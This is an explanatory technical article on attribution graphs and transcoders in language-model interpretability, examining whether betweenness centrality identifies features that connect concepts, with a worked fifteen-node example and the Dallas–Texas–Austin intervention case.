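# Betweenness centrality on attribution graphs as a way to find features that connect unrelated concepts in a language model

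## Attribution graphs and the idea of a feature in between

An attribution graph maps the internal steps a language model takes to produce one output from one prompt. Its nodes stand for the pieces of the prompt, the internal units that became active while the model processed it, and the candidate outputs. The weight of each arrow measures how strongly one node influenced another. Betweenness centrality, an older measure from the study of social networks, is how often a node lies on the shortest routes between other nodes. When a model connects two largely unrelated concepts, some internal unit may lie between them, and high betweenness might distinguish that unit from hundreds of others.

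Whether it would do so depends heavily on what the nodes and arrows are. Researchers construct both with the help of a second network trained for this purpose, because they can't look up either one directly in the model.

### Neurons, features and transcoders

Transformers, the standard kind of language model, process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a long list of numbers for each token's position. A series of layers updates these lists. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately using many simple units called neurons. Both parts add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the last position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

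Neurons make poor nodes for a map of this process because many of them seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), whose method most later work on attribution graphs follows, gives one likely reason as superposition, in which a model with more concepts to represent than neurons spreads each concept across many neurons. Polysemantic neurons would be especially misleading in a search for connections. One well-known example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If neurons were the nodes, a path through that neuron would appear to join cats to cars, even if the network had never related the two.

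The usual remedy is an auxiliary network that re-expresses the model's activations in a larger vocabulary. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, give the general recipe. An encoder takes a list of activations h and computes

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc),

and a decoder uses z to reconstruct some target:

reconstruction = W_dec z + b_dec.

The W's are matrices and the b's are constant offsets, or biases, all learned in training. The function f sets negative values (in some versions, all small values) to zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. z often has at least 32 times as many entries as h, and training favours accurate reconstruction from few non-zero entries, so a feature is a direction in the model's activations that is active on few inputs. It often has a readable meaning, which researchers infer from the texts that activate it most strongly and the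 output tokens it promotes.

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network trained to reproduce its own input. A transcoder instead takes an MLP's input and predicts that MLP's output, so it can replace that step of the computation, which lets researchers calculate how one feature directly affects another. Ameisen and colleagues prefer a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. They trained such transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's commercial model. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and an error of about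 21.7%.

In the autumn of 2026, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, reopened the question of whether features are needed at all. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay presented as a working hypothesis, argues that the field misread its classic examples of superposition. From preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, counting the two ends of a neuron's range separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports more systematic tests on a related model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised that model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given short written descriptions of neurons, a judge model could distinguish passages on which a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Ameisen and colleagues had earlier found,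 by their own measures, that transcoder features were much more interpretable than neurons. The two findings are compatible, since neurons may be interpretable even if features are more so.

The dispute matters for betweenness because an attribution graph can use neurons as its nodes. A neuron found in the middle of the graph would at least be part of the model, while a feature found there is part of a trained imitation of it, so someone has to check that the model works the same way.

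### The graph for one prompt

A cross-layer transcoder can replace a model's MLPs. When Ameisen and colleagues did this in the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of their test prompts. That is too inaccurate for explaining any particular output, so they correct the replacement model for each prompt. At every layer and position, they add a constant equal to the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's output. They also fix the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each other position) and the normalisation denominators (the numbers the model uses to rescale its activations) at their values from the original model's run on that prompt. The corrected model then matches the original's activations and output exactly, but only for that prompt.

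Freezing attention and normalisation also makes one feature's influence on another linear, because only addition and multiplication by constants remain between the first feature's output and the second's input. Doubling the activation of a source doubles its direct contribution to the target, and contributions from different sources add up. The only nonlinear step left is the threshold below which a feature stays at zero.

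The graph has four types of node. Token embeddings represent the prompt's tokens as they enter the model. Each feature node represents a feature active at one token position, so a feature active on three tokens has three nodes. Error nodes represent the part of the computation that the transcoder fails to reproduce. Output nodes represent the logits of likely next tokens; the circuit-tracer software adds tokens, starting with the most likely, until they cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. Arrows run from embeddings, features and error nodes to features and outputs. They always go from an earlier layer to a later one, so the graph has no loops.

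An arrow from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the linear effect of one unit of that activation on the target's input. To find w(s→t), one takes the source's decoder vector (what the feature writes), carries it through the frozen attention heads and the residual stream to the target's layer and position, and takes the inner product with the target's encoder vector (what the target reads). A cross-layer feature writes to several layers before the target, and the contributions add:

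w(s→t) = Σ d(s,ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ→t) e(t), summed over those layers ℓ.

Here d and e are the decoder and encoder vectors, and J is the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that collects all the frozen routes from layer ℓ to the target. The weight can be positive or negative. A source with activation 4 and a linear effect of −0.5 has an edge weight of −2, so it lowers the target's value.

A feature's input before the threshold is the sum of all the edges that arrive at it, plus the feature's bias. Ameisen and colleagues write this sum without a bias, but Hanna and colleagues include one in their encoder equations, as do Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) in *CLT-Forge*, a paper on an open library for training cross-layer transcoders. The bias belongs to the feature itself and has no arrow in the graph.

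The attribution graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so researchers prune it by removing nodes and edges that contribute little to the output. The standard procedure ranks nodes by their influence on the output logits over all routes, keeps the top nodes that together account for about 80% of that influence, and then prunes the remaining edges in a similar way. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. The pruned graph is still a lot to read, so researchers manually group features with similar roles into supernodes.

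In one of the first published examples, the 18-layer model is given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". In the simplified graph, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features that promote the right initial in the right place. Further along are features for saying "DA" and "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues tested these connections by steering, which means pushing a feature's activation up or down and measuring what changes. Setting either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" features to the negative of their normal value weakened the "DA" features, which shows that these intermediate features depend on both words.

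Attribution graphs explain other cases much less well, often because attention is frozen. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) addresses this by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each of the two positions. Its method uses sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, so influence through the MLPs is no longer linear. An ordinary attribution graph has no edge for a feature's effect on attention, so betweenness cannot find a feature that connects two concepts only by directing attention from one to the other.

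### Where the method stands in late 2026

Attribution graphs are easy to make. The circuit-tracer library handles models of up to 14 billion parameters, and people can use it without programming on Neuronpedia, a public website for inspecting features. In a joint review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues counted over 7,000 graphs made there. Training a cross-layer transcoder used to be the harder part outside the large laboratories, but Draye and colleagues trained one for the one-billion-parameter model Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on a single machine with eight GPUs. Individuals are also extending the approach. In November, nuppal (2026) described in *Tracing Feature Circuits* how to replace both the attention parts and the MLPs of the small model GPT-2 with transcoders.

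The laboratories that did much of the early work have since changed their priorities. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team was moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, from fully understanding a network's mechanisms to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to inspect activations directly.

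Some newer tools can be used to look for intermediate concepts without drawing a graph. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a language model to put an activation into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved "lens", a linear map that reads out the concepts present at a middle layer, including intermediate steps in the model's reasoning. These tools are fairly direct competitors to betweenness as a way to find features in between, but a graph also shows the connections on either side of the concept.

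### Betweenness and the idea of a broker

Freeman introduced betweenness in 1977, in work on social networks. According to MathWorld, an online mathematics reference, its purpose is to identify the members of a network who mediate communication between others. The standard example is two groups of people with one acquaintance in common. That person may know only a few members of each group, but every message between the groups has to pass through them. Betweenness is meant to find such brokers, whom a simple count of contacts would rank below hubs, the nodes with many or strong connections.

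For a node v the definition is

C(v) = Σ σ(s,t|v) / σ(s,t),

with the sum taken over all pairs of other nodes s and t that a path connects. σ(s,t) is the number of shortest paths from s to t, and σ(s,t|v) is the number of those that pass through v. A worked example from a sociology course page, *Betwenness Centrality*, helps with the fraction. Two people in a network are four steps apart, and eight different shortest paths link them, each with three people in between. Someone who lies on two of the eight gets 2/8, or 0.25, from this pair. Someone who lies on all eight gets 1. Repeating this for every pair and adding up gives the score.

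The formula applies to an attribution graph unchanged, except that paths must follow the arrows. No arrow enters a token embedding or an error node, and none leaves an output, so these nodes can only start or end a path. The definition above doesn't count the ends of a path, so only features can score above zero. Error nodes still affect the scores because paths can start at them. Part of a feature's score may therefore come from paths that connect nodes nobody can interpret to the output. That part could be large in a bad case. On one garbled request for malicious code, Ameisen and colleagues found that almost all the nodes on the garbled tokens were error nodes.

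The sum also weights every connected pair equally. Only a handful of pairs matter to a researcher who wants to know what links two particular concepts, but the score also counts thousands of irrelevant ones. Near-duplicate features can also divide shortest paths among themselves. In the acronym example, three features respond to "Digital" in different letter cases and contexts, and all three point to the same later nodes. If they were combined into a single node, the paths now divided among them would all pass through it.

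Freeman's measure suits a message that takes the shortest route, but influence in a language model runs along every route at once, and some of it is positive and some negative. Computing shortest paths also requires converting edge weights into lengths, because a large weight means a strong connection and so should become a short length. The choice of conversion rule can change which node ranks highest.

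### Position, causation and joining

The proposal is to compute betweenness for the features in an attribution graph and treat the highest-scoring features as the ones that connect otherwise unrelated concepts. This combines three claims about a feature that can be true or false separately: that it lies on many short paths, that it carries a causal effect from an earlier concept to a later one, and that it joins two concepts.

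The betweenness score measures only a feature's position in the graph as constructed, and a feature can have a central position for uninteresting reasons. For example, Ameisen and colleagues leave some features out of their diagrams as boring but necessary, such as those that mark a prompt as a maths problem. Such a feature could well lie on many paths without connecting anything of interest.

Showing causation requires intervening in the model, either by ablation, which sets a feature's activation to zero, or by steering. A feature that passes such a test is an intermediary feature. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", suppressing the "Michael Jordan" features or the "sport" features greatly changed the model's preference for "basketball", but suppressing one group had comparatively little effect on the other. The two groups therefore work in parallel, and neither is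 an intermediary for the other. Suppressing features for discussions of basketball, which the graph places between Jordan's name and the answer, also had a large effect on the answer.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how well attribution graphs predict the results of such tests. Across many pairs of features, they compared the influence that the graph assigns to one feature over another, counting all paths, with the measured effect of ablating the first on the second. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good but far from exact. They also compared how disturbances spread through the corrected substitute and through the real model. After one layer, the two patterns of change pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew markedly over further layers. These results give some support for reading causal effects off attribution graphs, especially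 over short steps rather than long chains. They do not directly support using betweenness, which the experiments did not measure.

The claim about joining is the most demanding. In a chain from A to M to B, the feature M may be a plain relay that responds to A and promotes B. A binding feature, in the sense needed here, is an intermediary feature that responds to the combination of two concepts and not merely to either one. ("Binding" is also the name of a different question, how a model keeps track of which attribute belongs to which entity, which Lindsey and colleagues list as a separate line of study.)

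Arithmetic gives a clear example, though digits are closely related concepts. When Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36+59, some of its features are active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Ameisen and colleagues established this by plotting each feature's activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Suppressing the features for the final 6 also suppressed these combination features and then the features for a sum ending in 5. The features that track the rough size of the sum stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95.

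Such features are mathematically necessary for some computations. For example, a general detector for "the sum is 5" cannot be computed from the digits without features in between. A feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from its sources, so its inputs on 1+4 and 2+3 must add up to the same total as its inputs on 1+3 and 2+4. If it is active on the first two, it must also be active on at least one of the others, neither of which equals 5.

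Even here, the labels were easy to get wrong. Working only from example texts, the researchers at first labeled a feature for the combination of 6 and 9 as a feature for a sum ending in 5. The edges also don't show whether a feature needs two concepts together or either one alone. Suppose a feature receives an edge of +2 from each of two concepts and becomes active when its input is above zero. With a bias of −3, either concept alone brings the input to only −1, so the feature activates only when both are present. With a bias of 0, either one is enough. The incoming edges are the same in both cases, so a score that uses only edges can't distinguish them. The two cases can be distinguished by running the model on prompts that contain just one of the concepts.

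## A small graph worked by hand: how edge weights decide the winner

A graph with fifteen nodes is enough to show how far a betweenness score depends on choices that a researcher makes before computing it. Node s is the source, perhaps a feature for a word in the prompt. Node t is the target, perhaps the logit of the answer. Thirteen features lie between them, on these routes:

- s→u→t, with weights 0.3 and 0.3
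- s→v→w→t, with weights 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2
- ten parallel routes of the form s→x→t, each through its own feature x, with weights 0.2 and 0.2

All the weights are positive for now. The features that connect s to t could be u alone, v and w together, or any of the ten x's, depending on how we turn weights into lengths.

### Brandes' algorithm

Computing betweenness directly from its definition means finding the shortest paths between all pairs of nodes, then going through all the pairs again for every node. With n nodes this takes on the order of n³ steps, which once made the measure impractical for networks of more than a few hundred people. *A Faster Algorithm for Betweenness Centrality* (Brandes, 2001) avoids the second stage, and common software libraries now use its algorithm.

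The algorithm makes two passes over the graph for each source node. The forward pass visits nodes in order of their distance from the source. For each node, it records σ, the number of shortest paths to it from the source, and its predecessors, the nodes immediately before it on those paths. Every shortest path to a node arrives through exactly one predecessor, so a node's σ is the sum of its predecessors' σ values.

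The backward pass starts at the farthest node and returns towards the source. It computes the dependency δ(y) of the source on each node y. This is the fraction of shortest paths from the source to a target that pass through y, summed over all targets. Brandes proved that

δ(y) = Σ σ(y)/σ(z) · (1 + δ(z)),

where the sum runs over the nodes z that have y as a predecessor. The ratio σ(y)/σ(z) is the fraction of shortest paths to z that come through y. The 1 counts z itself as a target, and δ(z) counts the targets that lie beyond z. Adding up a node's dependencies over all sources gives its betweenness.

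Suppose every edge has length 1 and the source is s. The forward pass finds u, v and the ten x's one step away, each with σ = 1, and w and t two steps away. The only predecessor of w is v, so σ(w) = 1. The predecessors of t are u and the ten x's, so σ(t) = 11. The route to t through w doesn't count because it takes three steps. In the backward pass, u and each x receive 1/11 from t, and v receives 1 from w.

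So v gets eleven times the score of u, although v is on no shortest path from s to t. Its point comes from the pair (s,w), because the only path from s to w goes through v. Node w gets a point from the pair (v,t) for the same reason. Both points remain under any rule for edge lengths. Nodes on a long chain therefore score for connecting other nodes on the same chain.

A restricted version of the score avoids this. The function *betweenness_centrality_subset* in the Python library NetworkX counts only the shortest paths from chosen sources to chosen targets. The formula is otherwise the same, and the code changes the backward pass in one place, adding the 1 only at chosen targets. With t as the only target, w passes nothing back to v in the example above, so v scores zero. If the shortest path were s→v→w→t, t would pass 1 back to w, and w would pass 1 back to v. The restricted score comes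 closer to measuring what links two particular things, so the rest of the example uses it for the pair (s,t).

In a graph with n nodes and m edges, the two passes for one source take about m steps if all edges have the same length. The full score takes on the order of nm steps, or nm + n² log n when lengths differ, because the algorithm then has to keep nodes sorted by distance. Brandes computed it for a network of 4,259 drug users and 61,693 links in 448 seconds, on a computer from around 2000. A pruned attribution graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, according to Ameisen and colleagues. Exact scores for a graph of that size take little compute, so there is little reason to use the sampling that some software offers for large graphs. Sampling can also change the ranking. In the seven-person example in Neo4j's graph database documentation, *Betweenness Centrality*,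 one person has the second-highest score, with 5 against 3 for the next two. When the software samples only two sources, all three tie.

### Turning weights into lengths

The same graph gives four different results under four common rules.

| Length of an edge | Route through u | Route through v and w | Each route through an x | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/weight | 6.67 | 7.50 | 10.00 | u |
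| −log(weight) | 2.41 | 2.06 | 3.22 | v and w |
| weight itself | 0.60 | 1.80 | 0.40 | the ten x's |
| 1 (hop count) | 2 | 3 | 2 | u and the ten x's, tied |

Using the weight itself as the length is usually a mistake, because it makes weak connections short and so selects the ten weakest routes. The mistake is easy to make in NetworkX because the function's parameter is called "weight", and only the documentation explains that it treats the values as distances. Passing attribution weights straight to it produces a ranking of the features on the weakest paths, with no error message as long as the weights are positive.

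Hop count treats every edge as equally good. Some software can only count hops. For example, Qiskit's *rustworkx.graph_betweenness_centrality* has no argument for edge weights. In our example, u then gets 1/11, the same as each x, although its edges are 1.5 times as strong as theirs. Direct edges cause a worse problem. In the acronym example from the previous section, the features for each word have edges straight to the output as well as routes through later features. If s had even a very weak direct edge to t, the distance between them would be one hop and every feature in between would score zero. The result would then depend entirely on whether the pruning step removed that edge.

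The usual remedy for weights that measure strength is to invert them. Opsahl, Agneessens and Skvoretz (2010), in *Node Centrality in Weighted Networks*, explain that Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest paths, treats edge values as lengths, so a tie that is twice as strong should be half as long. They also point out that, after inversion, a direct tie of weight 1, a two-step path with ties of weight 2 and a three-step path with ties of weight 3 all have length 1, so intermediate nodes add no length of their own. To control this, they propose the length 1/weight^α. An α of 0 gives hop count, an α of 1 gives 1/weight, and values above 1 favour longer chains of strong ties. In the fifteen-node graph, u wins for every α above 0 because the route through v and w ends in an edge of weight 0.2, and these rules heavily penalise a single weak edge. At α = 1, that edge has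 length 5, twice the combined length of the two strong edges before it.

Opsahl and colleagues also mention a later suggestion by Brandes to subtract each weight from an upper bound, such as the largest weight plus one. This also selects u (3.0, against 3.6 for the route through v and w and 3.2 for each x). But one very strong edge anywhere in the graph makes all the ordinary edges almost equally long, and the score then behaves like hop count.

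The rule 1/weight makes sense for something like travel time, since a message might cross a strong tie faster than a weak one, and the times for successive ties add up. It is hard to find anything in an attribution graph that adds up this way, because the strengths along a path multiply. If s accounts for 30% of u's activation, and u adds 0.3 to the logit of t, then s adds 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, to that logit by this route.

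The rule −log(weight) fits this better. The logarithm turns products into sums, so the length of a path with weights a, b and c is

−log a − log b − log c = −log(abc).

A path gets shorter as the product of its edge weights gets larger, so the shortest path has the largest product. The products are 0.09 through u, 0.128 through v and w, and 0.04 through each x. The route through v and w is the shortest because its two strong edges now make up for its weak one.

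An edge with a weight above 1 has a negative length, because its length is the −log of its weight. In the three-path example from Opsahl and colleagues, the products are 1, 4 and 27, so the lengths are 0, −1.39 and −3.30, and extra steps make a path shorter. Dijkstra's algorithm can give wrong answers with negative lengths, because it treats the nearest remaining node as finished, and a path to that node through a negative edge might later turn out to be shorter. An attribution graph has no loops, so a program can instead process the nodes layer by layer and find the shortest paths correctly whatever the signs of the lengths.

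Under the −log rule, dividing all weights by a constant c large enough that none exceeds 1 can change the winner. The division adds log c to the length of every edge, which penalises paths with more steps. Halving all the weights in the example reduces the product for u to 0.0225 and the product for v and w to 0.016, so u wins. With 1/weight as the length, dividing by a constant doesn't change the ranking. The −log rule is therefore meaningful only if the weights have natural units, which raw attribution weights lack.

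### Adding up all the paths

The products in the example suggest dropping shortest paths altogether. Let A be the matrix of edge weights, with one row and one column for each node. Its square A² contains, for every pair of nodes, the sum of the products over all two-step paths, and A³ does the same for three-step paths. Total influence is the sum over paths of every length:

T = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

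where I is the identity matrix. The series stops after finitely many terms, because a graph without loops has a longest path. From s to t, the two-step paths contribute 0.09 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.49 and the three-step path contributes 0.128. The total influence T(s,t) is 0.618.

The share of this influence that passes through a node v is

T(s,v) · T(v,t) / T(s,t).

The formula is exact in a graph without loops. Each path through v consists of one path from s to v and one from v to t, and multiplying the two totals covers every combination once. For v this gives 0.8 × 0.16 / 0.618, or 20.7%. The share for w is the same, since both features are on the same route. The share for u is 14.6%. Each x has 6.5%, and the ten together have 64.7%. (Shares of different nodes can add up to more than 100%, because a path through both v and w counts towards both.)

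Brandes computes betweenness with an expression of the same form. When v is on a shortest path from s to t, the fraction of shortest paths from s to t that pass through v is σ(s,v) · σ(v,t) / σ(s,t). The only difference is that total influence replaces the number of shortest paths with the sum of the edge-weight products along all paths.

With −log lengths, betweenness gives v and w the full score of 1 and every other feature 0, even though the other features carry almost 80% of the influence. The scores are also unstable. If the edge w→t weakened from 0.2 to 0.14, the product for that route would fall from 0.128 to 0.0896, below the 0.09 for u. The scores of v and w would then drop from 1 to 0, and u's would rise from 0 to 1, although the share of influence carried by v and w would only fall from 20.7% to 15.5%.

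The shortest-path rules that favour strong edges all miss the ten weak routes, even though together these routes matter most. If the ten x's are near-duplicates, they should count together as one supernode, which is then the main connection between s and t. If they have unrelated meanings, the influence is spread across them and no single feature is the main connection.

Multiplying weights is only valid if they are in the right units. In an attribution graph, removing s takes the amount A(s→u) away from u's activation a(u). This is a fraction A(s→u)/a(u) of the total, and u's effect on t shrinks by the same fraction as long as u stays above its threshold. The effect of s on t through u is therefore

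A(s→u) · A(u→t) / a(u),

and the plain product of raw weights is wrong by a factor of a(u). The cure is to divide each edge into a feature by that feature's activation. One can read the weights in the example as having this form already: s supplies 30% of u's activation, nodes outside the drawing supply the other 70%, and u adds 0.3 to the logit.

The correction can change which feature wins. Suppose instead that the weights are raw, that the drawing shows all the inputs, and that no feature has a bias. Then s accounts for all of u's activation, so the corrected weight of s→u is 1, as is the weight of every other edge that ends at a feature. The product along each route is then the weight of its last edge, which is 0.3 through u and 0.2 on each of the other routes, so u wins under −log too.

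Ameisen and colleagues apply a similar correction in the pruning procedure from the previous section. They divide the absolute value of each weight by the sum of the absolute weights of all edges into the same node, then compute (I − A)⁻¹ − I. Dividing this way keeps every weight at or below 1, so −log lengths would never be negative either.

There is some evidence that the resulting influence score reflects a feature's actual effect on the model's output. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in turn and measured how much the output probabilities changed. A feature's total influence on the output best predicted the size of the change, followed by the weight of its direct edge to the output and then its activation. The comparison did not include betweenness, so a well-chosen version might have predicted the change about as well.

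### Negative edges

Now suppose the edge u→t is −0.3, so u suppresses the answer. The product along the route through u becomes −0.09, and the total influence of s on t is 0.128 + 0.4 − 0.09 = 0.438. The shares are −20.5% for u, 29.2% each for v and w, and 91.3% for the ten x's together.

Standard betweenness software such as NetworkX and Neo4j can't take such a graph as it is, because it requires positive weights. The simplest workaround is to use absolute values, which makes every number in the example the same as before. With lengths of 1/|weight|, u still wins, and a researcher would report it as the feature that connects s to the answer, even though s makes the answer less likely through u. Absolute values also exaggerate the total influence, giving 0.618, about 40% more than the effect one would see on removing s.

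A researcher may well want to find u, because a feature that carries a suppressing effect is still an intermediary. The problem is losing the sign. Deleting all negative edges before computing the score is no better for finding such features, since u then has no route to t and disappears from the results.

Signed shares are undefined when the routes cancel out. If two routes carry +0.09 and −0.09, the total influence is zero, although each route has an effect. Reporting the signed amount T(s,v) · T(v,t) for each feature, without dividing by the total, is safer. Absolute values remain reasonable for pruning, which aims to keep anything with a substantial effect, whether positive or negative.

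### When two concepts meet

So far this section has covered features that lie between a source and a target. The proposal to use betweenness for unrelated concepts often involves a different structure, in which two concepts, a and b, both feed into a feature m. The "Digital" and "Analytics" features in the acronym example meet in this way.

The edges are a→m, b→m and m→t. There is no directed path from a to b, because the edge between b and m leads into m, so the pair (a,b) adds nothing to m's score. The pairs (a,t) and (b,t) each add one point, but only because m relays a and b towards the output. A feature that passed on two pieces of the same word would get the same two points.

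Ignoring the directions of the edges would create the path a–m–b and give m a point for it. This can make sense in a social network. In Neo4j's example, Alice and Bob both follow Carol, and no directed path leads from Alice to Bob. An analysis without directions gives Carol credit for connecting them, which is reasonable because she might introduce them. In an attribution graph, however, the path a–m–b carries no influence. T(a,b) is zero, and removing a would not change b. Ignoring directions also connects any two features that share a source. For example, a feature that marks the prompt as a maths problem might appear to connect everything it feeds.

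The restricted score is better at separating features that connect both concepts from features that receive only one. With a and b as the sources and t as the target, m scores 2 if all the shortest paths from both concepts pass through it, while a feature reached from only one concept scores at most 1. With total influence, one can compute the shares of a's and b's influence that pass through m, and rank features by the smaller share. This favors features that both concepts reach, but it doesn't show that m needs input from both to activate.

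Directed betweenness is easier to justify when the concepts form a chain, with a leading to m and m leading to b, because the score can then at least reflect a path along which a might affect b.

### Other kinds of betweenness

Network researchers noticed long ago that counting only shortest paths leaves out too much, and they have proposed many alternatives. *Zoo of Centralities* (Shvydun, 2025) catalogues more than 400 measures of a node's importance and classifies 28 of them as forms of betweenness. Two of the best-known alternatives can be computed by hand for the fifteen-node graph.

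*Centrality in valued graphs* (Freeman, Borgatti and White, 1991) treats each weight as the capacity of a channel. The maximum flow between two nodes is the most that can pass from one to the other through all channels at once, and flow betweenness measures how much of it has to pass through a given node. In the example, the route through u can carry 0.3 units. The route through v and w can carry 0.2, the capacity of its narrowest channel, and the route through each of the ten x's can also carry 0.2. The maximum flow is 2.5 units, of which u carries 12%, the route through v and w carries 8%, and the ten x's together carry 80%.

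Flow along a path is limited by its smallest edge weight, which makes it a poor model of influence. Reducing the weight of s→v from 0.8 to 0.4 would halve the influence through v and w but leave the flow unchanged, since 0.4 is still more than 0.2. Freeman and colleagues showed that flow betweenness and shortest-path betweenness agree on graphs without cycles when all capacities are 1. Their result is for undirected graphs, where two separate routes between the same nodes form a cycle. Attribution graphs have no directed cycles, but the fifteen-node graph has many cycles when edge directions are ignored, so the result doesn't apply to it.

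*A measure of betweenness centrality based on random walks* (Newman, 2003) criticises both measures for assuming that whatever moves through the network follows the best route to its destination. In Newman's example, A and B belong to different groups of people but know each other, and both also know C. Every shortest path between the groups uses the direct tie from A to B, so C gets no credit for connecting them, although news could easily travel through C. Newman instead imagines a message that moves to a randomly chosen neighbour at each step until it reaches the target. A node's score is the net number of times the message passes through it, averaged over all pairs of sources and targets. Newman uses the net number because a message can wander back and forth through the same node many times, and counting every visit gave mostly useless results.

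Newman also proved that this score equals the electric current through the node if every edge is a resistor and one unit of current enters at the source and leaves at the target. Newman's resistors are all equal, but a natural choice for a weighted edge is a resistance of 1/weight. The three kinds of route in the example then have resistances of 6.67, 7.5 and 10, the same numbers as in the first row of the table. Current divides among all the routes in inverse proportion to their resistance, with 11.7% going through u, 10.4% through v and w, and 77.9% through the ten x's. This gives the many faint routes a larger share than total influence does, and it ranks u above v and w. Since current can run along an edge in either direction, it would also flow from a to b through m, which brings back the false path between two concepts that only meet there.

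The pruning procedure of Ameisen and colleagues already computes something equivalent to a random walk that respects the direction of the edges. The walk starts at the output and steps backwards, choosing each incoming edge with a probability equal to its normalised absolute weight, until it reaches a token embedding or an error node. For a graph with one output, the probability that the walk passes through a feature is exactly that feature's influence score. The score used for pruning is therefore already a form of betweenness that counts all directed paths to the output. Anyone proposing to add shortest-path betweenness has to explain what it would find that this score misses. The best answer is probably that it can be computed for pairs of features in the middle of the graph, but so can the share formula.

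*Centrality and Network Flow* (Borgatti, 2005) gives the general argument behind these comparisons. It classifies network flows by the routes they can take (only shortest paths, any path, or walks that may repeat nodes and edges) and by how they spread (moving from one node to the next, being copied to one neighbour at a time, or being broadcast to many at once). Each standard centrality formula fully applies to only some of these combinations. Betweenness suits a parcel, which is in one place at a time and takes the shortest route.

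Unlike a parcel, influence in a language model takes every route at once. It also spreads somewhat like a broadcast, because a feature writes to the residual stream and any number of later features can read the result without using it up. Flow and current both require the amount entering a node to equal the amount leaving it. Influence meets this requirement only going backwards, where one can divide the credit for a feature's input among its sources with only the bias left over. This is why the backward walk works, at least when the edges all have the same sign.

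One reply to Borgatti's argument is that shortest paths may be a good approximation even when other paths exist. *Network connectivity analysis via shortest paths* (Noschese and Reichel, 2025) describes them as providing the most important transmission between nodes and gives navigation apps as an example. That comparison doesn't help much here, because a driver chooses one route. For an attribution graph, the approximation would be good if one path carried most of the influence between s and t. In the small graph here, the strongest path carries about a fifth of it. In a real graph, the strongest path's share is the largest path product divided by the total influence.

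The other reply is that a centrality score need not model flow. *A Graph-Theoretic Perspective on Centrality* (Borgatti and Everett, 2006) sets the flow argument aside and describes centrality measures as summaries of a node's involvement in the walks through a network. On this view, u's high score under 1/weight correctly reflects that u lies on the path whose reciprocal weights have the smallest sum. The score gives no reason to expect u to carry more of the effect of s on t than w does, and in this graph u carries less.

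## Dallas, Texas, Austin: an intermediary confirmed by intervention

To test whether betweenness finds intermediaries, researchers need a prompt whose intermediary they already know. The most studied one is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could reach the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it could have memorised it from a similar sentence in its training data. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that the model takes the two steps and also uses a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

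### The routes from Dallas to Austin

The researchers sorted the main features of the attribution graph by hand into six supernodes: Dallas, state, capital, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". The Texas group contains several features that respond to different kinds of Texas-related text. None is specific to Dallas or Austin, and on this prompt they seem to represent the state together. The "say a capital" features also vary. One promotes US state capitals, and another mostly promotes the capitals of countries, although it is most active on lists of US states and their capitals.

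The graph has four main routes:

- The Dallas features, with some help from the state features, activate the Texas features.
- The capital features activate the "say a capital" features.
- The Texas and "say a capital" features both raise the probability of "Austin", partly through direct edges to the output and partly by activating the "say Austin" features.
- An edge from the Dallas features to the "say Austin" features bypasses Texas.

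### Inhibiting the groups

To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited one group of features at a time in the real model, setting the features to −2 times their normal activation. They had fixed the labels and groupings beforehand. Without intervention, "Austin" has a probability of 98%.

- Inhibiting Dallas reduced the Texas and "say Austin" features to zero but barely affected "say a capital". The model named other state capitals, mainly Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%).
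- Inhibiting Texas reduced the "say Austin" features to about a fifth of their normal activation and the probability of "Austin" to 6% or less.
- Inhibiting capital weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas largely unchanged. The top answer became "Texas" (66%).
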